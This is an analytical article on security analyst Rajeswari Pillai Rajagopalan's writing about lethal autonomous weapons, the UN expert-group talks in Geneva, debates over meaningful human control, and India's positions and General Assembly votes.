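# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on lethal autonomous weapons and the UN talks in Geneva

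## Rajagopalan, autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra. Her books cover Chinese military strategy, nuclear security and space policy, and she has edited two collections on technology and future warfare. She also works on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats have argued about these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They disagree about which weapons count as LAWS, how much control people must keep over them, and whether new rules should be legally binding.

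According to ASPI, Rajagopalan was an assistant director at India's National Security Council Secretariat, a government staff office for security policy, from 2003 to 2007. She then joined the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, and became director of its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. From 2018 to 2024 she wrote a weekly column on Asian strategy for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asia-Pacific affairs. She later moved to ASPI. Her career has given her inside knowledge of Indian security policy. India is important in the Geneva talks because it provided the first chair of the UN expert group on LAWS and can block any decision there.

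Rajagopalan was technical adviser to a UN "group of governmental experts" from July 2018 to July 2019, by the dates The Diplomat gives. The UN uses that name for many bodies, and hers dealt with preventing an arms race in outer space. Readers could confuse it with the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (the GGE), which is a separate body. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, chaired the GGE's first session in November 2017, and Rajagopalan never held that post. Her own staff job in government had ended ten years earlier, so Indian delegates' statements in the GGE are not evidence of her views.

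### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of LAWS, and the definition would determine which weapons a rule covers. The closest thing to a common text is the GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025). It defines a LAWS as one or more weapons combined with other technology in a single working system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out those tasks. Roughly, identifying means recognising an object as a tank, selecting means choosing that tank over another, and engaging means firing on it. Under the draft, a system still counts as a LAWS if a human has set the parameters of the target.

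According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the sessions, the chair put the word "identify" back into the draft and added that last clause to meet concerns that the word would narrow the definition. If a person has typed in what a target looks like, for example, a government could argue that the person did the identifying and that the weapon falls outside the rules.

Delegates were still arguing over the wording in 2026. According to a UN transcript, Israel's representative welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" and recalled Israel's concern that "functionally integrated", a phrase in the earlier draft, was ambiguous and potentially broad. In a working paper for the August session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope.

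National definitions differ much more. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared the ones that governments had submitted. In 2021, eleven governments, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, defined LAWS by the "critical functions" of identifying and engaging targets without human intervention. France added a much stricter requirement, that the weapon be able to modify its own programming and set its own objectives. In 2018, China described a fully autonomous weapon that nobody can terminate once it is deployed. In 2022, Russia described LAWS as prospective weapons that do not yet exist on the battlefield.

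On any of those last three definitions, a ban would cover few or none of the weapons now in service. Carnegie reports that experts have warned that definitions of this kind draw attention away from the legal and ethical problems of existing weapons. Some evidence from Russia's own arsenal suggests that the Russian description is out of date. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, describes the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, labelled it "autonomous". A post on the Red Cross's blog, ICRC (2023), cautions that much of the public information about such weapons comes from sources close to manufacturers, who are not neutral either.

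### A worked example

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an officer launches one to search a particular valley for two hours and strike vehicles that carry air-defence radars. The officer chooses the area, the time limit and the type of target, and the drone's sensors determine which vehicle it strikes and when.

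| Decision | Who or what makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| To use force in this valley | The officer | Before launch |
| The boundaries of the search area | The officer | Before launch |
| The two-hour limit | The officer | Before launch |
| The kind of target, as a range of radar frequencies | The officer, within what the engineers built | Before launch |
| Whether a signal matches that range | The software | In flight |
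| Which matching vehicle to strike | The software | In flight |
| The moment of the strike | The software | In flight |
| Whether people nearby make the strike unlawful | Nobody, unless the officer is watching and can call it off | In flight |

This munition is a LAWS under the GGE's draft, since the officer's choice of parameters does not exclude it from the definition. It is not one under China's 2018 description if the officer can call it back. Its status under American policy is less clear. The Pentagon directive that Just Security quotes treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets or specific target groups "that have been selected by an operator". A lawyer could argue that the officer selected a group, the radar vehicles in this valley, while another could reply that she wrote a description and left the software to select the targets.

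Whether she has enough control is a separate dispute. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) sets out the argument that she does in its discussion of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can hover for up to nine hours in search of radar emissions. On this view, the Harpy's behaviour remains predictable because it cannot learn or change the rules of its mission, and a human operator has chosen the area and frequency range beforehand.

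This is right, but the officer can predict only the kind of object the munition will hit. At launch she does not know which vehicle it will hit, when, or who will be next to it. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires her to spare civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Both judgements depend on the circumstances of the strike, which can change quickly. For example, a radar truck that stood alone on a ridge at noon may be next to a clinic by half past one.

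The type of target also matters. The earliest loitering munitions targeted air-defence radars, whose emissions are a fairly good sign of a military object. Later ones have also been used against people, including in populated areas, according to the ICRC post. No comparable signal distinguishes a fighter from a civilian, so an argument that works for the Harpy does not apply to later munitions used against people.

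### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Meaningful human control is the standard that comes up most often in this dispute. It is the proposal that people must keep real, informed control over attacks, though what this means is also disputed. *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British group that works on the law of weapons, established the phrase in the debate.

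The critique started from a contradiction between two British government statements. In March 2013 a minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to a human, and had said this would be "entirely legal" as long as the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 concluded that "human control" meant too little by itself. Nobody envisaged a weapon for which humans set no parameters at all, so if setting parameters were enough to count as human control, a promise of human control would rule nothing out.

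The group's own version of meaningful control has three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object counts as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several target objects, but the group holds that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target and its surroundings.

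Whether the officer in the valley took the positive action that Article 36 asks for depends on the meaning of "attack". She did if the attack began when she launched the munition, but nobody did if it began ninety minutes later, when the software selected a vehicle.

The three requirements rest on a claim about law. The Ministry of Defence had written that distinguishing civilians from combatants and judging proportionality would be "difficult for a machine to solve", which suggested that better software might one day solve them. Article 36 replied that these rules have no fixed solution. A commander must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, no formula determines when the harm becomes excessive, and the rules draw their authority from people who could break them and choose not to. This will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, because if a machine killed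 fewer civilians than a soldier would, the missing moral choice might seem unimportant. The argument is stronger against people who accept that a human must answer for each strike but leave that human with nothing to decide.

In November 2013 the group took its case to Geneva in a memorandum for diplomats, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). One passage describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is part of the process but controls nothing. The memorandum then discusses sensor-fused munitions, which are already in use. They search a small area for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. Engine heat is only a proxy for "enemy vehicle", and a tractor, a lorry or a school bus may give off heat too. Article 36 argued that a human stays in control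 of such a weapon because the area is small and fixed and the time is short, so a commander can be expected to know what else is there. By that reasoning, each extra hour and each extra kilometre reduces the control held by the officer in the valley, even though the munition's rules never change.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people had begun to speak of meaningful human control without saying whether they meant control over the weapon system, its critical functions or individual attacks. A government can accept a requirement for control over the system but reject one for control over individual attacks. The GGE's draft instead uses the expression "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says states should ensure this by limiting the types of targets and the duration, area and number of engagements, and by making sure that the weapon can be deactivated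 in time or can destroy or disable itself. The officer's two-hour limit and fixed valley partly meet these requirements. The draft also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and whether the officer does this is open to dispute.

### The convention and its consensus rule

Article 36 addressed its memorandum to delegates of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. The convention is a framework, and the rules on weapons are in five separate protocols. Protocol V, for example, requires a state that has fought a war to mark and clear the explosive remnants in territory it controls. A treaty on LAWS could become a sixth protocol.

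The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. The convention had 125 member states when the GGE first met, which meant that a proposal with 124 supporters could still fail. The rule covers procedure as well as substance. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of a CCW conference, in a dispute over the rights of observers. The consensus rule also affects drafting. The GGE's text opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", which lets a government go along with a paragraph and later reject the whole text.

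LAWS reached the CCW's agenda in 2013, when, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The experts could discuss and report but had no mandate to negotiate. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, one of the member states' periodic reviews of the convention, created the GGE to build on these meetings. The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW still cites the conference's Decision 1 as the group's origin. The first session ran from 13 to 17 November 2017. The UN disarmament office's page, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists technological, military, ethical and legal questions as the group's business. Non-member states, international organisations and campaign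 groups may take part, but only the convention's members decide.

### Binding instruments and softer norms

Members of the GGE have disagreed from early on about what it should produce. A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that legally obliges the states that join it. A member state that uses a forbidden weapon breaks the law, and other states can hold it to its obligation. Softer norms are principles, declarations, codes and confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information between armed forces. They carry political weight but are not legally binding, so a government that ignores one risks little beyond its reputation. The GGE's eleven guiding principles on LAWS are softer norms.

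According to Digital Watch, delegations have proposed four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, and no new measures, on the ground that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The options are not wholly mutually exclusive. As a precedent for starting with a political text, Carnegie cites the UN General Assembly's 1963 declaration of legal principles for outer space, which was followed by a treaty four years later.

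A treaty binds states more tightly, but governments that cannot agree on what a LAWS is may decline to sign. A treaty without the main military powers would leave out many of the states best able to build the weapons. In its 2013 paper, Article 36 predicted that a ban would have some effect even on states that did not join, because it would stigmatise the weapons, but the group gave no evidence for this.

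Under its most recent mandate, from 2023, the GGE was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not could work on the same paragraphs. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The Review Conference that November ended with a pledge of further talks to develop new rules within two years. It did not produce the commitment to binding rules that around 100 countries had wanted, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026).

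## Rajagopalan's views on autonomy, human control and rules

Rajagopalan has written far more about space, nuclear weapons and Asian strategy than about LAWS. Her member page on the website of APLN, an Asia-Pacific disarmament network, lists more than seventy of her articles from 2022 to 2024. None of the titles mentions autonomous weapons, although she may discuss them in the articles themselves. The main sources for her views on LAWS are short passages in two books she edited for ORF and the journal Global Policy.

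The most detailed of these passages is in a chapter Rajagopalan wrote with two ORF colleagues. The three authors recommend political agreements as a first step, because the major powers cannot agree on more. In the texts discussed here, Rajagopalan neither calls for nor opposes a ban on LAWS, and she does not specify what people must keep control of.

### The dangers she describes

In her introduction to *Future Warfare and Technology*, Rajagopalan (2022) writes that AI-enabled weapons are "concerning because of their dangers to human lives". The remark is part of her summary of a chapter by Lieutenant General Ravindra Singh Panwar, so it may be his view in her words. But she adds that the legal and ethical issues he raises underline "the need for global regulations", which suggests that she accepts the need. This is the closest she comes to a judgement on autonomous weapons when writing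 alone. She does not say what the regulations should contain or whether they should be binding.

Her chapter with Samyak Rai Leekha and Pulkit Mohan, in the same book, covers the dispute in more detail. The three write that critics raise three objections based on humanitarian law: LAWS may fail to tell civilians from combatants, cause disproportionate civilian harm, and breach the requirement that states check whether a weapon complies with international law. Supporters reply that an army could sacrifice machines instead of soldiers, and that a weapon without emotions might harm fewer civilians. They also say it may be too early to judge whether LAWS are legal, since armed forces could use them where few civilians are present, such as at sea.

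The authors do not judge between the two sides. They cite the same 2019 article by Panwar for both the objections and the replies, so the passage is weak evidence of what Rajagopalan herself believes. The argument about the sea is good, and it resembles Article 36's point that a commander's control depends on knowing what else is in the area. But it supports a rule about where armed forces may use LAWS and gives no reason to delay making rules.

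Writing alone, Rajagopalan has been more specific about a different danger, that new technology could make nuclear war more likely. In *Managing Nuclear Risks*, a column for The Diplomat, Rajagopalan (2019) wrote that AI and hypersonic weapons raise new questions about deterrence. Hypersonic weapons are very fast missiles that are hard to detect and counter. She explained that this could tempt a government to strike first in the hope of killing the enemy's leaders or destroying its nuclear forces.

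She argued that even if no government plans such an attack, the fear of one could lead others to adopt "launch on warning", which means firing nuclear weapons before the incoming missiles land. Countries with smaller arsenals, such as China, might build more warheads so that some would survive. Hypersonic weapons could also carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a cautious defender would have to assume that any it detected were nuclear. Rajagopalan did not describe a similar chain of events for AI.

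Three years later, she and her co-authors repeated the argument about surprise attack in very similar words, but referred to "emerging technologies" instead of hypersonic weapons. This broader claim is less convincing. A hypersonic missile leaves a government little time to react, but a loitering munition that circles a valley for two hours does not threaten nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons would fit the argument only if they could find and destroy targets such as missile launchers or submarines, and she and her co-authors do not claim that these weapons can.

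### Human control

Rajagopalan does not set out a standard of human control in any of these texts. Her 2022 introduction mentions human control only as one of the issues in Panwar's chapter. In their chapter, she, Leekha and Mohan mention human judgement only when they report the supporters' argument that its absence may reduce civilian harm. They do not endorse this argument, which is nearly the opposite of the case for meaningful human control.

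She came closer to taking a position in the introduction to the second book, *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies*. In it, she and Sameer Patil, another ORF analyst, summarised a chapter by Laura Bruun on how AI could make it harder to tell genuine accidents from violations of humanitarian law (Rajagopalan and Patil, 2024). Bruun argues that armed forces need to understand these risks better to ensure that they obey the law and that humans remain accountable. The editors called her argument, in a sense, "a precautionary tale" for all critical technologies in warfare, which is a fairly clear endorsement.

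However, accountability is different from control. A court could hold the officer in the valley responsible for a strike she had no real chance to prevent. Accountability was only one of Article 36's requirements, and Rajagopalan and Patil do not discuss the others.

The Indian government has been more explicit than Rajagopalan. In a submission to the UN on military AI, it called human judgement and oversight "essential" to reduce risks and comply with humanitarian law. Rajagopalan may well agree, but she does not repeat this statement in these texts.

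### India's caution

She also does not discuss India's caution about a treaty on LAWS, but she has criticised its passivity in the related international debate on drone rules. In *Why India's Drone Policy Needs a Rethink* (The Diplomat, 2018), she wrote that New Delhi had not been as active as it could be. She called this a "lost opportunity" and advised India to take part because new global rules would affect its interests. She also doubted that the country's slow and poorly coordinated bureaucracy would allow it to do better.

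The column mentions military drones, but the rules she had in mind were mainly those of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil aviation. She did not mention the GGE. Her complaint does not fully apply to LAWS, because India was chairing the GGE at the time and so was not absent from the talks. At most, it suggests that she would want India to help write any rules on LAWS instead of waiting for others to do so.

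Rajagopalan also writes in the column that "blanket bans do not work", but she is referring to civilian drones, not LAWS. In October 2014 India's aviation regulator required anyone who wanted to fly a drone to get approval from several authorities, which in practice was close to a complete ban. People kept flying drones anyway, most of them imported. A regulator's failure to stop civilians from flying drones is poor evidence about whether a treaty could stop armies from using a weapon.

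According to The Diplomat's summary of her April 2024 column on Australia's defence strategy, Rajagopalan again criticised India's hesitance on "hard security issues", warning that it could hold back the country's relationship with Australia. She has criticised the Indian government despite her ties to it. ASPI records that in 2020 she co-chaired a group on strategic technologies for a government report on science policy.

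### A ban, a treaty or softer norms

Rajagopalan and Patil mention a ban in only one sentence, where they report that a "growing chorus of voices" wants a global prohibition on LAWS because of the weapons' "purported violation" of humanitarian law. The word "purported" distances them from the legal claim, but they do not reject it. They add that several countries are trying to deploy such technologies as quickly as possible.

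The only recommendations are in the 2022 chapter, and they cover space, cyber operations, nuclear weapons and AI together. Rajagopalan and her co-authors start from the view that the world must regulate these technologies to avert disaster. Governments agree that military uses need rules, but they disagree about the type and scope. For example, some want to regulate only wartime use, while others want to cover every stage from research to deployment.

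The authors describe a split over binding rules in the GGE on LAWS. Both camps have criticized compromise proposals, for doing too much or too little. The GGE adopted its guiding principles in 2019, but the authors note that critics find them "rather vague". The authors attribute the lack of agreement on new technologies to competition among the major powers.

They then ask whether legally binding measures are the ideal solution, but do not answer directly. They propose that, while states cannot agree on the threats or the remedies, governments should consider other options "as the first step to reduce such threats". These include transparency and confidence-building measures, exchanges of information, and hotlines between important offices such as military operations centres. They also suggest technical norms for safer offensive operations. Because many of the technologies have both civilian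 and military uses, they want companies and non-governmental organisations to have a central role in shaping norms.

They favour starting with softer measures because states might agree to them. They do not argue that a ban would be wrong or that armies need LAWS, and they do not treat treaties as dependable. They point out that the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without agreement on a plan of action, and that trust in the treaty is declining. In their view, rules depend on political commitment whatever their legal form, and the lack of consensus among major powers is the biggest obstacle to carrying out old agreements and making new ones.

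The chapter is more convincing about what governments might accept than about how to control LAWS. The authors accept that norms "always struggle" against core national interests, a phrase they quote from an article on cyber norms. If a government regards LAWS as vital to its defence, a declaration will probably not restrain it. Confidence-building measures such as hotlines are easier to agree on because they don't require governments to give up any weapons, but for the same reason they do little to limit LAWS.

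In her 2019 column, Rajagopalan was open to binding rules on missile defence. She suggested that it might be time to consider a wider version of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a Cold War agreement that restricted American and Soviet defences against missiles. She argued that nuclear deterrence depends on each side remaining vulnerable, so better defences could undermine it and set off an arms race. She also wrote that making and enforcing rules both require some consensus among powers. Her doubts seem to be about whether governments will agree to binding rules, and she gives no sign of objecting to them in principle. She does not, however, propose a narrower treaty on LAWS, such as one banning only weapons that target people.

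### Rules for outer space

Rajagopalan has written much more about security in space than about autonomous weapons. Governments face a similar choice between treaties and voluntary rules in space, and she gained direct experience of the subject as a technical adviser to the UN's outer-space expert group. That role does not show which kind of rule she prefers, because a technical adviser supports a group's work and does not decide its position.

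Rajagopalan's main concern is that attacks on satellites could lead to nuclear war. In 2019 she wrote that systems for detecting nuclear attacks and commanding nuclear forces rely on satellites far more than they did a few decades ago. In the 2022 chapter, she and her co-authors explain that a cyberattack on a satellite is cheaper and easier to deny than other methods. They cite her 2019 paper for UNIDIR, in which she warned that such attacks could cause permanent damage without anyone identifying the attacker. By contrast, they expect that if a state used an anti-satellite weapon, others would have to respond at once, because no government would want such attacks to become normal.

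She also sees space as an area of competition with China. *The Future of War in South Asia*, a 2021 ORF collection, includes her chapter on anti-satellite weapons as a response to Chinese capabilities. Its editors, Joshi and Das (2021), describe the chapter as a call for attention to China's growing abilities in space and their consequences for the region. The collection's chapter on autonomous weapons at sea is by Malcolm Davis, not Rajagopalan.

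Rajagopalan does respond to Davis on space in her introduction to the 2022 book. Davis recommends a "dual-track" policy, in which governments strengthen space law and norms while investing in deterrence and in satellites that can withstand attack. She replies that the pursuit of deterrence and resilience "appears to be inevitable" but will probably make space "a lot more fragile".

She has since written a good deal about norms. APLN's list of her articles for 2023 includes "Defining 'Responsible Behavior' in Space Is a Growing Necessity" and "A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security". In April 2024 she wrote about a resolution by Japan and the United States on weapons of mass destruction in space, which Russia vetoed. According to the summary in The Diplomat, the resolution was meant to "reaffirm and extend critical norms" against placing such weapons there. The Outer Space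 Treaty of 1967 already forbids states to put them into orbit, so the resolution would have reinforced a binding rule.

In December 2024, Rajagopalan wrote about the difficulty of agreeing on new rules for space. According to a summary by Open Forum, an Australian website that carried the article, she thinks states "must revitalise existing measures" and consider them in international debates. This is again a practical argument, since reviving measures that governments have already accepted should be easier than negotiating new ones. But as the Russian veto shows, a major power can also block a text that largely restates an existing rule.

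Rajagopalan probably sees voluntary norms as something governments can adopt in the meantime, whether or not a treaty follows. These texts do not support the idea that she sees them as a permanent substitute for treaties, since she values the existing treaty-based norm against weapons of mass destruction in space and was willing to consider a new treaty on missile defence. But she does not clearly present norms as a step towards a treaty either. The "first step" in the 2022 chapter is towards reducing threats, and the chapter does not commit to a binding agreement as the next one.

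### Applying her arguments to autonomous weapons

Rajagopalan does not apply her work on space to LAWS in these texts, so most comparisons between the two are inferences. The exception is her argument about consensus, which the 2022 chapter applies to both space and AI. That argument does not depend on the CCW's consensus rule, because even if governments negotiated a treaty in a forum where no single state could block it, they would still need the major military powers to join and obey it.

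Rajagopalan and her co-authors note that emerging technologies make traditional arms-control inspections more difficult. This probably applies to LAWS too, since whether a munition waits for an operator's approval may depend only on a software setting, which its owner could change after the inspectors leave. This makes a treaty harder to enforce, but it is not an argument for softer norms, because a voluntary promise about software is just as hard to check.

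Hotlines would reduce some of the dangers. If an autonomous drone crossed a border by mistake and destroyed a guard post, one government could call the other to explain the malfunction, which might prevent retaliation. But a hotline would not protect patients in a clinic next to a targeted radar truck. Confidence-building measures address misunderstandings between governments, whereas much of the case against LAWS is about the civilians they might kill.

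Other parts of her reasoning depend on features of space. An attack on an early-warning satellite could look like the start of a nuclear war, so even rivals have a strong shared interest in leaving such satellites alone. Few autonomous weapons now give rivals a comparable reason for restraint. A "consequence-based approach", if it means judging actions by their effects, would also miss much of what is in dispute about LAWS, because a burnt-out truck looks the same whether a person or software selected it as a target.

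Norms for space can also build on the Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. No treaty specifically bans LAWS, so voluntary principles on them can reaffirm only the general rules of humanitarian law. Governments disagree about what those rules require of a weapon that selects its own targets.

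## India's position and its chairing of the expert group

India has resisted opening treaty negotiations on LAWS, but it does not reject all rules on them. Its diplomats say they favour binding arms-control agreements in principle, and in 2025 they proposed a ban on using a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons. They have been most consistent in arguing that the CCW is the right forum.

### Early statements

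In 2014 India urged CCW members to strengthen the convention through "increased systemic controls on international armed conflict", without widening the technology gap between countries. In 2015 it argued that states should judge LAWS by how their spread would affect international security, as well as by whether they comply with the law.

India repeated its call for "increased systemic controls" in April 2016, at the last informal meeting before the GGE. Arun Mohan Sukumar, who then ran ORF's Cyber Initiative, reported in The Wire, an Indian news site, that India did not yet think it "prudent" to adopt either a narrow or a broad definition of autonomy or meaningful human control. India also warned that LAWS must not encourage governments to use force more often because they expect fewer casualties, which is a serious objection to the claim that replacing soldiers with machines saves lives.

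"Systemic controls" could mean anything from export rules to a treaty. Sukumar thought India was suggesting that international law should constrain LAWS, and that it did so because it lagged behind the countries building them.

### Gill as chair

When the CCW's members created the GGE in December 2016, they chose India to chair it. In a second article for The Wire, Sukumar put this down partly to India's predictable record on disarmament and partly to the lack of opposition from the five permanent members of the Security Council. He warned that India would have to balance the members' conflicting positions without steering the group towards one camp. He noted that Indian officials had hardly discussed AI in warfare among themselves, so India may not have had a detailed position to promote.

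A chair can suggest topics, circulate discussion papers and draft reports, but cannot overrule anyone under the consensus rule. Amandeep Singh Gill set out his plan in the introduction to a collection of essays from UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office. He wanted the group first to establish the facts about the technology and its military uses, and to agree on what terms such as "meaningful human control" meant. Governments could explore policy options "in the next stage". This order made sense for a group that could not agree on what a LAWS was, but it also suited governments that wanted no new rules soon.

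Teicher (2017), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, reported that 86 countries took part in the first session in November 2017. By then, only 22 states had backed a pre-emptive ban. The participants all agreed that LAWS must comply with humanitarian law but disagreed about whether such weapons could. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a daily report for Reaching Critical Will, wrote that every state thought some human control was necessary, though they differed on what kind and over which functions.

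France and Germany proposed a political declaration. According to Teicher, the United States and Russia thought it too early to negotiate even that, and their objection was enough to stop it. Acheson described a catch-22 over definitions. Britain said it was too early for a ban because nobody had defined the weapons, while Israel said it was too early to define them.

When reporters asked Gill about the slow pace of the talks, he replied, "The robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge", according to AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017). He said it would be unwise to rush. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told AFP that countries had no time to waste. Gill's reply was true but did not address her point that armed forces and defence companies were already spending heavily on weapons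 that select and destroy targets without human control.

In his remarks as chair, Gill was not speaking for India, which stated its own position at the meeting. Bedavyasa Mohanty, an ORF analyst who attended as an independent observer, wrote in The Wire that India called for a balance between the lethality of these weapons and military necessity, and took a "wait-and-watch approach". In a statement to the CCW that year, India (2017) also welcomed the decision to create the GGE. Gill's caution matched his government's, but American and Russian opposition, which a more impatient chair would also have faced, is enough to explain why the session produced so little.

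### The guiding principles

Gill chaired the GGE for two more weeks of meetings in 2018, in April and August. The group's August report listed ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019, under a chair from North Macedonia, the group added an eleventh, and the CCW's members endorsed all eleven that November.

Four of the original ten principles concern law and responsibility. Humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, humans stay responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command, and states should check whether new weapons are legal. Under two others, governments should guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, and assess and reduce risks during design and testing. Under the remaining four, states should consider whether the technology could help armies obey the law, avoid describing the weapons as if they were human,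 avoid hindering peaceful uses of the technology, and treat the CCW as the appropriate forum.

The principle added in 2019 allows "human-machine interaction" to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, provided the weapon's use complies with international law. It does not require anyone to approve or supervise a particular strike.

The Carnegie Endowment credits India with an "instrumental role" in leading the group towards the principles. That seems fair, since ten of the eleven date from Gill's time as chair. Some of the principles match India's views, especially those on peaceful uses and the CCW. But Russia, the United States and the other states had to accept the list too, so the match does not show that Gill used the chair to promote Indian policy.

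### The General Assembly votes

In 2023 Austria took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice, first in its First Committee and then in the full Assembly, and the totals differ because some delegations are absent or change their vote.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) | India |
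|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Against in both |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained in both |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | In favour in committee |

The plenary figures are from the UN's voting records, the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and its successors of 2024 and 2025. Secondary accounts sometimes mix committee and plenary votes. Carnegie, for example, combines the 152 votes in favour in the 2023 plenary with the five votes against in committee. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) names those five as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) records that Niger then abstained in the plenary, which left four votes against.

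In its mild 2023 resolution, the Assembly stressed that the problem was urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. Carnegie suggests that India voted against it because the GGE had the necessary experts, years of work to build on, and the support of the main military powers.

These reasons to prefer the GGE do not fully explain India's vote against the resolution. According to the record of the committee's debate, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the United States opposed any parallel process on LAWS but still supported the resolution. South Africa thought the Secretary-General's report unnecessary, so it abstained on the paragraph on it and supported the rest, which India could also have done.

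India explained its thinking more fully in March 2024. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) warned delegates against "generating parallel sets of rules", which he thought would further weaken the multilateral system. He said that India favoured binding instruments in principle, but that "much more work" was needed before meaningful negotiations on one for LAWS. In the meantime, India could support what this report calls a softer norm, a "politically binding instrument" based on the guiding principles.

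That November India (2024) abstained on the next resolution and complained again about parallel mandates. It also voted against a paragraph that mentioned human rights law and international criminal law, arguing that both were outside the committee's remit. India also objects to human rights law on substance. Explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI, India (2025) said it does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict, which it considers to be governed by humanitarian law. Human rights law generally permits killing only as a last resort, so applying it to LAWS would restrict them more tightly.

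India voted for the 2025 resolution in committee. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, without specifying them, and abstained on the paragraph about human rights law. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". India could therefore support it without moving the talks out of the CCW.

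### What India would ban

In *AI in the military domain*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General, India argued that any rules should cover the uses of military AI, not the underlying technology, and should respect "national jurisdiction and competence".

India's working paper for the GGE, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), applied the same approach to LAWS. By then India was willing to offer a definition, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if humans are "out of the loop" while it identifies, selects and engages a target. India would prohibit the use of fully autonomous LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate the use of all others. This resembles the "two-tier" approach that France, Germany and five other European countries proposed in 2022.

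The proposed ban would add little to existing law, which already forbids armies to use a weapon that they cannot use lawfully. India would also narrow the rules a good deal by excluding uncrewed vehicles, weapons already in use with a human "in" or "on" the loop, and weapons not designed for use against people. (A human in the loop approves each strike, while one on the loop supervises and can intervene.) The loitering munition described earlier targets radar vehicles, so it would probably fall outside the rules even if the officer could not call it back.

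India accepts that human judgement and oversight are essential but says they may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, much like the principle the GGE added in 2019. By this standard, an officer who sets the search area and target type before launch might have exercised enough judgement. India also holds that "ultimate responsibility" always rests with the human operator or user, but it wants other forums to settle when a state is responsible. The officer could therefore be blamed for the strike, while the GGE left open whether her government was liable.

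Each government would implement the rules "in accordance with national policies and requirements". The technical safeguards India recommends, such as automatic deactivation and rigorous testing, would be voluntary. They are sensible precautions, but other states would have little basis to complain if a government ignored them.

India made similar points at a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva on 15 June 2026. It co-sponsored the meeting, although it had not endorsed the 2023 REAIM declaration. According to NDTV, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh said responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". He asked for "equitable access" to AI for developing countries and warned that the growing number of separate initiatives carried a "real risk of fragmentation".

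### Why India is cautious

*India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, gives several reasons for this caution. One is that India has two hostile, nuclear-armed neighbours. Another is that China is adding autonomy to its forces. India also does not want a treaty that preserves the lead of more advanced countries.

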